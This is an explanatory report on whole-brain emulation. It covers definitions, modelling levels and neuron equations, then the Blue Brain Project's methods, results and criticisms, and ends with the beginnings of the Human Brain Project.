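# Whole-Brain Emulation, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project: Feasibility, Cost and the Problem of Mapping a Brain

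## What emulating a brain means and what it would take

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a brain on a computer by modelling the causes of its activity as well as its outward behaviour. Popular writing often calls it "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the field after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the next seventeen years and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

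Neuroscientists could use such models to run experiments that living tissue does not allow, and clinicians could use them to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Some researchers also hope they will lead to AI systems built more like human minds. Two large European programmes, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, built computer models of brain tissue on a scale that drew wide attention and criticism. Other laboratories mapped the wiring of worms, flies, fish and small pieces of mammalian brain.

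### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. Its membrane holds the inside of the cell at a negative voltage, typically around −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open in a chain reaction and a brief electrical pulse, a spike, runs along the axon. Human cortical neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second. Many neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* instead pass on smoothly varying voltages and rarely or never spike.

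An axon usually meets another cell at a synapse. The arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Some neurons also share direct electrical contacts called gap junctions. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. In this report, the word means a map at the level of single synapses, though it sometimes refers to maps of whole brain regions.

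An emulation would also need neuromodulators and learning rules, which do not appear as lines on such a map. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and the small proteins called neuropeptides, change how neurons and synapses respond over seconds to hours, so the same wiring can produce different activity in a hungry animal and a fed one. Synapses also change in strength with experience. A learning rule specifies how much a synapse strengthens or weakens, given the activity on either side of it and the chemical signals around it. Most such rules descend from one the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, that neurons firing together set off a lasting change in the connection between them.

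### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition. Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and the system produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, because even three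 connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with slightly different starting states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might have done, but not exactly what it did.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Years of video and speech would improve the imitation,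 but would still leave open whether the model behaved as it did for the same reasons as the person.

Everyday usage is looser, and neuroscientists call almost any computer model of neural tissue a simulation. To mark where emulation begins, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, list the requirements of a "minimal brain emulation". The model must

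- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, which have no shape and simply sum their inputs and fire at a threshold, and
- run at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets the requirements on the list is a candidate emulation, but researchers must separately measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the living brain.

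The list makes a large concession by leaving out learning and neuromodulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that an emulation whose synapses never changed would resemble a severely confused person unable to form new memories. Schons, the report's lead author, argues in the companion essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include activity-driven changes in wiring, hormones and other modulatory systems, and some non-neuronal cells. According to Schons, no existing model has all of these.

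"Whole brain" also needs a definition, since authors use the term inconsistently. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. A model of a human brain could meet this threshold without the entire brainstem, because the cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, which leaves less than one billion for everything else. The web edition sets a stricter threshold of 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume, which makes such an omission harder.

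### How much detail is enough

Any emulation leaves something out, and researchers disagree about what can safely be omitted. Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the options in eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at their workshop. From level 4 onward, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
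|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
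| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

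The level of detail largely determines how much computing power, data and understanding of the brain an emulation needs. The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level. Coarse models need less computing but far more understanding, because someone has to work out what a brain region does before replacing it with a module. Finer models rely on better-known physics but need enormous amounts of data.

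On this account, emulation requires scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine details beneath it. An engineer, for example, can predict a computer's logic operations without tracking its electrons. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one scale, between atoms and the whole organ, below which the details can be ignored. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

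An informal poll of experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The evidence reviewed in the roadmap is mixed. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so tiny disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. About 200 chemical species help strengthen and weaken synapses, although many of them may be redundant ways of performing a few basic functions.

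How much detail an emulation needs depends on which details change the behaviour the modeller wants to keep, and theory cannot settle that. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a strictly empirical question. They want researchers to answer it first in small animals, where almost everything can be measured, by removing one ingredient from the model at a time and seeing how its behaviour changes. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) likewise proposes using functional tests to decide how much detail to keep.

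Sandberg and Bostrom rate success on a separate scale from level of detail. The scale starts with a parts list and a complete scan, which are not yet emulations. A functional emulation would produce brain-like activity such as sleep and waking states, a generic one would show the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and an individual one would keep most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. They also list consciousness and personal identity as criteria, but set them aside as too poorly understood to test.

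### Equations for a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the usual point neuron in large models and belongs to level 4. It treats the membrane as a leaky container for charge:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage, u₀ the resting voltage, R the membrane resistance, I(t) the incoming current, and τ a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When u reaches a threshold θ, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

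As an example, a neuron might rest at −70 millivolts and fire at −50, with τ = 20 milliseconds and R = 100 megaohms. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamperes gives R · I = 30 millivolts, so without a threshold the voltage would climb towards −40. The voltage follows u(t) = −70 + 30 · (1 − e^(−t/20)), with t in milliseconds. It reaches −50 when 1 − e^(−t/20) = 2/3, at t = 20 · ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then resets to −70 and the current continues, the neuron fires about 45 times a second. With half the current, the voltage levels off at −55 and the neuron never fires. At the original current, a computer working in steps of 0.1 milliseconds needs about 220 updates to reach the first spike.

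In a network, the current into neuron i is a sum over the neurons j that connect to it, each contributing its recent spikes multiplied by a weight wᵢⱼ. A connectome shows which weights are nonzero, and modellers can make a first guess at how large they are from the number or size of the synapses. The values of τ, R and θ have to come from other sources.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical description in 1952, based on recordings from the giant axon of the squid:

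C · dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are currents of sodium, of potassium and of a general leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. m, h and n stand for gates that open and close as the voltage changes. Each follows its own equation, which for m is dm/dt = α(V)·(1 − m) − β(V)·m, where α and β are the rates of opening and closing. Because the spike in the Hodgkin-Huxley model arises from the currents, rather than being written in by hand as in an integrate-and-fire model, a modeller can ask what a drug or mutation that blocks a sodium channel would do to it.

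That realism requires more computing power. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich counted about 5 operations per millisecond of activity for an integrate-and-fire neuron and about 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, figures that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. Izhikevich's own simplified model takes 13 and reproduces as many firing patterns as Hodgkin-Huxley, or slightly more. It doesn't represent any actual channel, which is some evidence that a model may be able to reproduce the pattern of spikes without the underlying biophysics. However, the comparison covers only the cell body, not the dendrites.

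Multi-compartment models include the dendrites, which point neurons leave out. The modeller divides the cell into pieces, gives each piece its own voltage and ion channels, and adds a current between neighbouring pieces proportional to their voltage difference. Unlike a point neuron, the model can then represent a branch that produces a local spike or responds strongly only when two inputs arrive together. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes. By the roadmap's estimate, one compartment per synapse would mean about 10^15 compartments for a human brain.

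A more detailed model also has more parameters to set, and recordings often don't determine their values. Fitting studies have found that different combinations of ion-channel conductances can produce the same neural activity. A model may therefore match every recorded voltage but have the wrong internal causes, which makes it a simulation rather than an emulation by the definitions above. Silencing a cell or blocking a channel in both the animal and the model, then comparing the results, helps distinguish between the candidate models.

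### Recording, mapping and running

Sandberg and Bostrom held that emulating a brain requires the ability to scan it, interpret the scan and run the resulting model. Zanichelli and colleagues instead list recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and emulating it with a body. With this change, they acknowledge that a scan of dead tissue may not be enough.

The structure-to-function problem is predicting how neurons behave from their shape, wiring and molecules. The roadmap ranked estimating model parameters from images as the hardest and least understood step. Structure carries a good deal of information about function. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021, for example, that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. But an ordinary electron-microscope image does not capture everything that affects function. Some synapses are "silent" because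 they lack a receptor they need to respond normally, yet they look like working synapses in such an image.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but usually in only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging can cover about a million neurons in mouse cortex, but its fluorescent signal follows firing slowly and indirectly, and most experiments take between 1 and 30 readings a second. Modellers use some of the recordings to set a model's parameters and hold back others to check its predictions. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best results covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

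To map a brain after death, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Segmentation software then assigns the pixels in the images to neurons. People or other software proofread the result, rejoining neurons that the segmentation split and separating those it merged. This proofreading has been a main source of cost in mammals. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and it can also label proteins that electron microscopes miss.

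A running model needs sensory input and something to move, so an embodied model connects the simulated brain to a simulated or robotic body. Each movement then changes what the brain senses next. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. How closely the body must match the original is disputed. A person's learned movements are suited to their own limbs, and hormones affect mood and drive, which favours a close copy. But people can lose limbs, organs and even their hearing without losing their memories or becoming someone else. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an adequate body would do for early emulations, which might need time to learn to use it.

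### From worm to human

Most work on emulation concerns five species. The figures below come from both editions of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, except those in the last column, which are calculated by division.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Neurons compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | – |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 | 330 times |
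| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 | 1.4 times |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | 500 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | 1,200 times |

The fish larva and the fly have similar numbers of neurons, but each of the other steps between species is a jump of several hundredfold or more. Brain volume grows even faster, because larger brains can be less dense. A fly has roughly twenty times as many neurons per cubic millimetre as a mouse, so the mouse has 500 times the fly's neurons in about 11,000 times the space. Computing demands depend on the number of neurons and, above all, synapses, but the work of slicing and imaging depends on volume, so it rises more steeply than the neuron counts suggest.

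The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", on which the achievable fidelity depends on how fine, complete and updatable the available measurements are, as well as on the number of neurons. The worm's 300 neurons, for example, would have fitted on a 1980s computer, but it bends and twists so much as it crawls that, as Schons reports, the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of those neurons.

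Mouse brain tissue scatters light, which confines imaging of single cells to roughly the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no method of recording all 70 million of the mouse's neurons at once. Anyone who wants to model a whole mouse or human brain will have to infer most of its activity from its structure and from measurements on small samples.

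## The Blue Brain Project, 2005 to 2024

The Blue Brain Project set out to rebuild a mammalian brain on a computer from its cells upward. It ran from July 2005 to December 2024 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It received about 300 million francs in Swiss public funding. Markram's team simulated multi-compartment neurons with realistic ion channels, roughly level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. They could not measure the wiring between so many neurons, so they inferred it from the neurons' shapes and positions.

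### From a rat column to a human brain and back to a mouse

Markram made his name by recording from connected pairs of neurons. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* credits him as the first to "patch" two living neurons at once, in 1994, using fine glass pipettes to measure the signals that passed between them. His laboratory later recorded from thousands of cells in the somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch, mostly in rats about two weeks old, whose brain tissue is easy to see through under a microscope.

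Blue Brain used these recordings as data for the components of its model. EPFL and IBM launched the project on 1 July 2005 with a Blue Gene supercomputer of 8,192 processors. Markram (2006) set the first target as a neocortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, with about 10,000 neurons. He argued against using point neurons because any function can be engineered in many ways. A simple network that performs a task therefore tells a biologist little about how the brain performs it.

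His forecasts varied. In February 2006 he expected an accurate column within two years, a cellular model of the whole neocortex within five, and a cellular model of the entire brain in about "the next decade". He estimated that a human brain would need roughly a million times more computing power than the column, though better software and special chips might close much of that gap. He said he might be wrong by "a decade or two". That May, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he told an audience at the university that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime".

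As of November 2008, EPFL planned to have a functional model of the human brain by 2015, according to IBM's *École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne builds the first biologically accurate, functional model* (2008). On 22 July 2009, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a brain and that "we can do it within 10 years", after which a hologram would address the conference. The passage, which made him famous, is included in the transcript of Noah Hutton's documentary *In Silico*, hosted by Film Platform (2024).

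The project's target dates kept changing. In 2011 it had a model of about a million cells and was planning a model of a rat brain for 2014 and of a human brain for 2023. The goal of modelling a human brain then passed to the Human Brain Project, which Markram also founded and which won European Union funding in 2013. Blue Brain continued to work on rodents, and its declared aim became a model of the mouse brain. In 2006 Markram had thought the mouse might be the best species to begin with, because geneticists have so many tools for it. He chose the rat because the small size of mouse neurons made it hard to record from their dendrites.

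Markram later played down the simulation's purpose. Yong (2019) reported in *The Atlantic* that Markram said he had never meant it to do much of anything, and had pitched it as a test bed for scientists to try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. His 2006 article does list testing theories of disease among the benefits. But he went further in that article and also wrote that the simulation could help track "the emergence of intelligence" and generate new theories of consciousness.

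### How the models are built

The method changed little over 20 years, while the data and software improved. The most developed model built with it is of rat somatosensory cortex. The team released this model in draft in 2024 and published the final version in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team assembled the simulated tissue, and *Part II* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made it active.

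The modellers first place the cells, starting from a digital atlas that marks each region's boundaries and layers and the direction of the cortical surface at every point. They take the density of neurons at 100 depths from stained slices of rat cortex, and use further stains and gene-expression data to divide these neurons into types. Software then scatters cell bodies through the volume at the measured densities and assigns each to one of 60 shape types, 18 excitatory and 42 inhibitory.

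The software then gives each cell body a copy of a real neuron's shape. The team had 1,017 traced neurons to cover 4.2 million positions, or about one for every 4,000 cells. For more variety, they joined the axon of one traced neuron to the dendrites of another of the same type. The software picks a shape that suits the position, so that a tall neuron doesn't stick out of the top of the cortex, and turns it to face the surface. Most of the traced neurons came from slices of tissue, and slicing cuts off long branches. Even after software repairs, the axons were reliable only to about a millimetre from the cell body.

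At this stage the modellers can make a first check by comparing how much of the model's volume dendrites and axons fill with published measurements. Dendrites filled 23 to 47 percent, depending on depth, compared with 26 to 46 percent in the measurements. Axons filled 2 to 11 percent, compared with 17 to 24 percent. Reimann and colleagues attribute the axon shortfall to the many axons that enter this part of the cortex from elsewhere, which the model leaves out.

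The third step gives the neurons their electrical behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm tests many combinations of ion-channel densities in the cell body, dendrites and start of the axon. It keeps and varies the combinations whose simulated voltages come closest to laboratory recordings in features such as firing frequency, spike shape and membrane resistance. The team ran this search for a sample of neurons, copied the resulting densities to others of the same electrical type, and threw out any copy whose behaviour strayed too far from the recorded average.

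The next step, placing the synapses, has drawn the most argument. Software finds every place where an axon passes close enough to another neuron to form a synapse. These near-contacts greatly outnumber real synapses, so the software has to remove most of them. Removing them purely at random would follow a simple version of Peters' rule, which predicts connections from the overlap of axons and dendrites. Blue Brain's algorithm adds the condition that all the near-contacts from one neuron to another tend to be kept or removed together, because cortical neurons usually connect through several synapses or none. It keeps removing near-contacts until the density of synapses along each axon matches measured values.

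The team could not use proximity to place connections longer than a millimetre, because the traced axons do not extend that far. For these it used a second algorithm, which distributes synapses between regions according to tracing experiments in mice. The experiments show how strongly one region projects to another, which layers the fibres reach and which parts of the two regions correspond. The finished model has 9.1 billion local synapses and 4.1 billion longer-range ones. Synapses formed by fibres from the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, bring the total to 14.2 billion.

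The team then specified how each synapse behaves. In the model, an arriving spike releases packets of neurotransmitter from a limited pool, with a probability that depends on the calcium level around the cell. Some synapses weaken when spikes come in quick succession and others strengthen. The team took the values from paired recordings of the kind Markram had pioneered and extended them to the many pairs of cell types that nobody had recorded. Across 27 measured types of connection, the size of the model's responses correlated almost perfectly with experiment (r = 0.99), but the team had fitted the synapses' strength to measurements of this kind, so the result mainly shows that the fit worked. The variation in responses from one spike to the next correlated less well (r = 0.63, across ten types of connection).

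At this point the model was silent. A piece of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain loses most of its input, and Isbister and colleagues estimated that their model lacked about two synapses for every one it contained. To compensate, they injected a randomly fluctuating, current-like signal into each cell body. Nine parameters set the signal's strength for different groups of cells, and a tenth sets how noisy it is.

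### What the two rat models reproduced

Markram and his colleagues published the first full product of this method in *Cell* in October 2015, as *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. Their model covered about 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. It had 31,346 neurons of 55 shape types (Nolte and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*), with about 8 million connections made up of 37 million synapses (Newton and colleagues, 2021, *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*). The project put the data online through a public portal, described in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015).

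The team set the 2015 model's parameters from measurements of single cells and synapses, and kept recordings of whole networks for comparison. When they raised the simulated calcium level, the network switched from irregular firing to synchronised waves. At calcium levels near this switch, it reproduced several patterns that experimenters had seen in living animals. For example, neurons fired in a typical order at the start of a burst of activity, and some closely followed the activity of their neighbours while others fired largely independently of it. These are statistical features of cortical activity in general. The model had no body or task, and received no input from other cortical areas.

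The later model is about 140 times larger and covers eight neighbouring parts of the somatosensory cortex, though not the area that serves the whiskers. The paper describing it is also more explicit about which data were used for tuning. The team adjusted the outside input until each group of cells fired, on average, at the same fraction of the rate recorded in living animals. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, so the recorded rates are too high by an unknown amount. The team therefore tried ten fractions, from a tenth of the recorded rates to the full rates, along with different levels of calcium and noise.

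They chose among these settings using recordings of how the cortex responds when something moves a rodent's whisker. They fed recorded thalamic spikes into seven columns of the model and compared the timing of each layer's response with the recordings. Of 72 combinations of settings, 21 passed. The match was close, but inhibitory cells in layer 4 responded too late and some excitatory cells stayed active for too long or too short a time.

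Isbister and colleagues then fixed one combination and used it to repeat three more experiments. In the first, experimenters had used light to silence excitatory cells in layer 4 and found that cells in the layers above responded less to a whisker movement. The model gave the same result. The modellers then cut only the direct connections from layer 4 to the cells above, which isn't possible in an animal. The response fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that layer 4 excites those cells directly rather than through inhibitory neurons.

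The second experiment was done in the visual cortex, where activating one class of inhibitory cell changes how strongly other neurons respond to the contrast of a pattern. The model's touch cortex, given an equivalent pattern, showed most of the same changes. However, the original experimenters had found contrast-tuned cells in a second inhibitory class, and the model's touch cortex had none.

The third tested how well different inhibitory cells pick up a signal carried by excitatory ones. Stimulating 10 excitatory cells had been enough in a slice of tissue. In the model, stimulating 10 produced almost no response, but the signal came through clearly with 1,000. The team had expected to need more cells, because synapses are less reliable and background activity is higher in a living brain than in a slice. The figure is a prediction that still has to be tested in an animal, so it can't yet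 count as confirmation.

These tests are better evidence than the firing rates, because the modellers did not tune the network to pass them, but they covered only a small part of the model. When the team ran all eight regions at the overall firing level used in the three tests, the network fell into synchronised bursts resembling epileptic activity. It was stable at lower levels. Isbister and colleagues treat this as a prediction that real tissue couldn't sustain higher rates either. But they had calibrated the outside input on the seven columns, and the full model had 45 percent more internal synapses per neuron, so the bursts could also mean that the larger model needed retuning.

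### The whole-mouse model

The project's last and largest product was a model of the entire mouse brain. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* gives the final totals as 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. Many brain regions have few or no traced neurons to copy, so the team wrote algorithms that grow artificial dendrites with the same branching statistics as real ones, and others that grow axons across the brain.

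The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the outcome as a reference model that captures "average information" about neurons and their connections, not a copy of any particular mouse's brain. The model has detailed neurons in most regions and simplified models in less-studied ones. The project also built separate models of the brain's blood vessels, supporting cells and energy supply.

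There is much less evidence about how the model of the whole mouse brain behaves. The Blue Brain Project's *Blue Brain’s Scientific Milestones* cites three papers under the heading of validating digital tissue, two about the rat cortex models described above and one about a region of the rat hippocampus. None compares activity across the whole simulated mouse brain with recordings from a mouse. EPFL says its algorithms can simulate the whole mouse brain, and there is no reason to doubt that the program runs, but the project left largely open whether the simulation behaves like a mouse brain.

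By the criteria for a minimal brain emulation, the model does well on the number of neurons, the variety of cell types and the level of detail, but falls short on the connectome because its synapses are estimates.

### Inferred wiring and borrowed data

Critics objected from early on that statistically plausible wiring differs from measured wiring. Reimann and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating two electron-microscope studies inside their model. The first had examined fragments of axon in a small block from layer 4. Many of the fragments seemed to connect preferentially to particular parts of their target cells. The model reproduced this for most parts, though too many of its axons favoured the main upward-pointing dendrites. The apparent preference came largely from the rule that synapses between the same two cells survive together. It appeared when the researchers applied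 that rule in a simple statistical model of the data, but vanished when they pruned synapses one by one.

The second comparison, with a mapped piece of mouse visual cortex, went less well. Proximity correctly predicted the targets of one major class of inhibitory neuron. It failed for the cells that wrap their synapses around the bodies of excitatory neurons, and for those that mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells. To match the first of these groups, the researchers had to delete 97 percent of its near-contacts on the wrong parts of the target cells. In a real brain, some molecular signal or later pruning presumably rules out synapses in those places, and neither can be inferred from the shapes of the neurons.

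The corrected wiring changed the model's behaviour. Inhibitory cells needed more outside input to reach their normal firing rates. Responses to a whisker movement grew stronger in the upper layers and slightly weaker in the deep ones, and they arrived later in every layer. So a mistake in the wiring rules can alter the results, even when the total number of synapses on each axon is about right.

Reimann and colleagues argue that their method is no less reliable than the usual alternative, which is to set the probability of a connection between two cell types from paired recordings. Published values for a single pair of types range from zero to 88 percent. One laboratory tested 150 pairs of large neurons in layer 5 of the mouse visual cortex and found no connections, while electron microscopy of the same area found 13 in 154 pairs. They also consider wiring based on shape alone useful as a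 baseline, because where a real connectome differs from it, as with the inhibitory cells, some other rule must be affecting the connections.

This is a fair defence of the model as a tool for studying cortex in general, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to emulate an individual. If a rat has learned that a certain texture means food, the memory probably depends on which of its synapses grew stronger, and a model built from averages doesn't include that information. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the method could at best lead to a generic emulation of the species.

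A second objection concerns where the data came from. The rat model represents an animal about 14 days old, but the team adapted its atlas from one of an adult rat, shrinking it by about 3 percent. The data on long-range connections came from mice. According to the methods section, the neurons that the team newly stained in living animals also came from mice, aged 52 to 60 days. The whisker recordings used to select the model's settings came from the one part of the somatosensory cortex that the model leaves out.

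Reimann and colleagues acknowledge all this and list their assumptions in a table. They reply that mixing data sources is universal, citing a review in which all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits did so in some way. The review shows how scarce the data are, but not how large the resulting errors might be. A complete set of measurements from a single animal would resolve the question, but no such set existed for any mammal when they built the model.

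Yong reported a broader criticism from the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay. She agreed that a simulated brain would be extremely valuable for testing ideas, but thought the plan was circular because neuroscientists would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build the simulation. Markram had argued as early as 2006 that synthesis could begin before the data were complete, because a partial model helps show which experiments to do next. The failed predictions about inhibitory wiring support him to some extent, but they are a modest return on 300 million francs, and the electron microscopists had already measured that wiring.

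### Many parameter sets, one behaviour

A resting membrane gives a simple case of recordings that don't determine a model's parameters. If the channels' gates stay fixed, the voltage settles at an average of the values at which each current would stop, weighted by conductance:

V = (gNa·ENa + gK·EK + gL·EL) / (gNa + gK + gL)

Suppose ENa is +60 millivolts, EK is −90 and EL is −60. Sodium, potassium and leak conductances of 0.5, 4 and 5.5 then give a resting voltage of −66. Conductances of 1, 6 and 3 give the same voltage. The total conductance is 10 in both cases, so the two cells also respond identically to a small injected current. An experimenter who recorded only the resting voltage and this response could not tell the cells apart. Blocking the sodium channels would distinguish them, because the first cell would drop to about −73 millivolts and the second to −80.

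Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in 2004 that the same problem affects whole circuits. They studied the network that drives the filtering movements of a lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence. Their computer model had one cell for each group and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell, with different ion-channel densities, and five or six possible strengths for each synapse. This gave 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths. They simulated every pairing, a little over 20 million circuits.

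About 450,000 of these, or 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters for every feature checked, including its period and the timing of each cell's bursts. The successful circuits often differed greatly. A synapse could be weak in one and many times stronger in another, with other differences compensating. Real animals vary in a similar way. Marder's laboratory later found that stomach rhythms that look alike across crabs at normal temperatures can break down differently when the water gets too warm.

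For Blue Brain, the difficulty begins with the densities of ion channels. The evolutionary algorithm finds one set that matches the recordings, but other sets might match them equally well and respond differently to a drug or a new input. Averaging carries a related risk. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues averaged the conductances of a group of model neurons that all behaved alike and got a neuron that behaved differently. A reference brain built from average data could go wrong in this way at many points.

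Isbister and colleagues try to limit the problem by fixing each parameter once they have set it. For example, they fit a synapse's strength to recordings from pairs of cells and never readjust it to improve the network's behaviour. They could have matched almost any recording if billions of synapses were free to vary, so a match with only ten free parameters at the network level is stronger evidence for the model. The three test experiments also help, because silencing a layer can distinguish between models that otherwise look the same.

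Freezing is a serious but partial answer. It prevents the modellers from hiding an error at one level by adjusting another, but it can't show that the frozen values were right to begin with. A set of channel densities that fits for the wrong reasons will pass unchanged into every larger model built on it. The network data also didn't single out one combination of settings, since 21 succeeded. Those 21 lay next to one another in the range the team explored, unlike the scattered solutions in the lobster circuit. Markram had objected to simple models in 2006 because there are always many ways to engineer a function, and detailed models turned out to have the same weakness.

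### Closure and the Open Brain Institute

Blue Brain ended in December 2024. In its closing statement, EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* calls the mission complete because the team had developed all the main algorithms needed to build faithful digital copies of the brain. That goal is much easier than the one Markram announced in Oxford. Ten years after that talk, there was no simulated human brain, and by the end the project claimed only an initial draft of part of one.

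The project left a large body of usable work. More than 350 people worked on it and published nearly 300 papers. At a neuroscience conference in October 2024, the team previewed a public platform containing most of what they had made. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) lists more than 5,000 traced neurons, over 100,000 electrical recordings and a total of about a petabyte of data. Other laboratories can use the neuron models and simulation software even if they do not share Markram's ambitions.

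The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, launched in March 2025 to run the platform. It offers "virtual labs" in which researchers can explore the mouse atlas, build simulated tissue and run experiments on it without writing all the software themselves. The institute has also taken over development of the project's open-source programs.

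## The Human Brain Project's proposal, money and 2014 dispute

With the Human Brain Project, Markram moved from rodent cortex to the human brain and from Swiss funding to a European budget announced at 1 billion euros. EPFL coordinated the project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and had more than a hundred partner institutions. In its first year, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it. Seven months later, its board took control away from Markram and his two fellow directors. The dispute was about both the science and the handling of money, which were linked by the EU's funding rules.

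### A contest meant to help industry

In 2009 European Commission officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services. They planned a contest to select "flagships", ten-year technology projects that would each get at least €1 billion, and called for proposals in July 2010. Stefan Theil, who investigated the contest for Scientific American, describes it as industrial policy as much as science.

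The Commission judged candidates on scientific vision, benefit to society and the size of the research community involved. Markram's group prepared its proposal at EPFL over several months, with Commission money, and submitted it in October 2012. In January 2013, a jury of 25 chose it and a project on the material graphene from six finalists. The Commission never named the jurors, saying that it wanted to protect them from repercussions. They came from different fields, and at least one was a neuroscientist.

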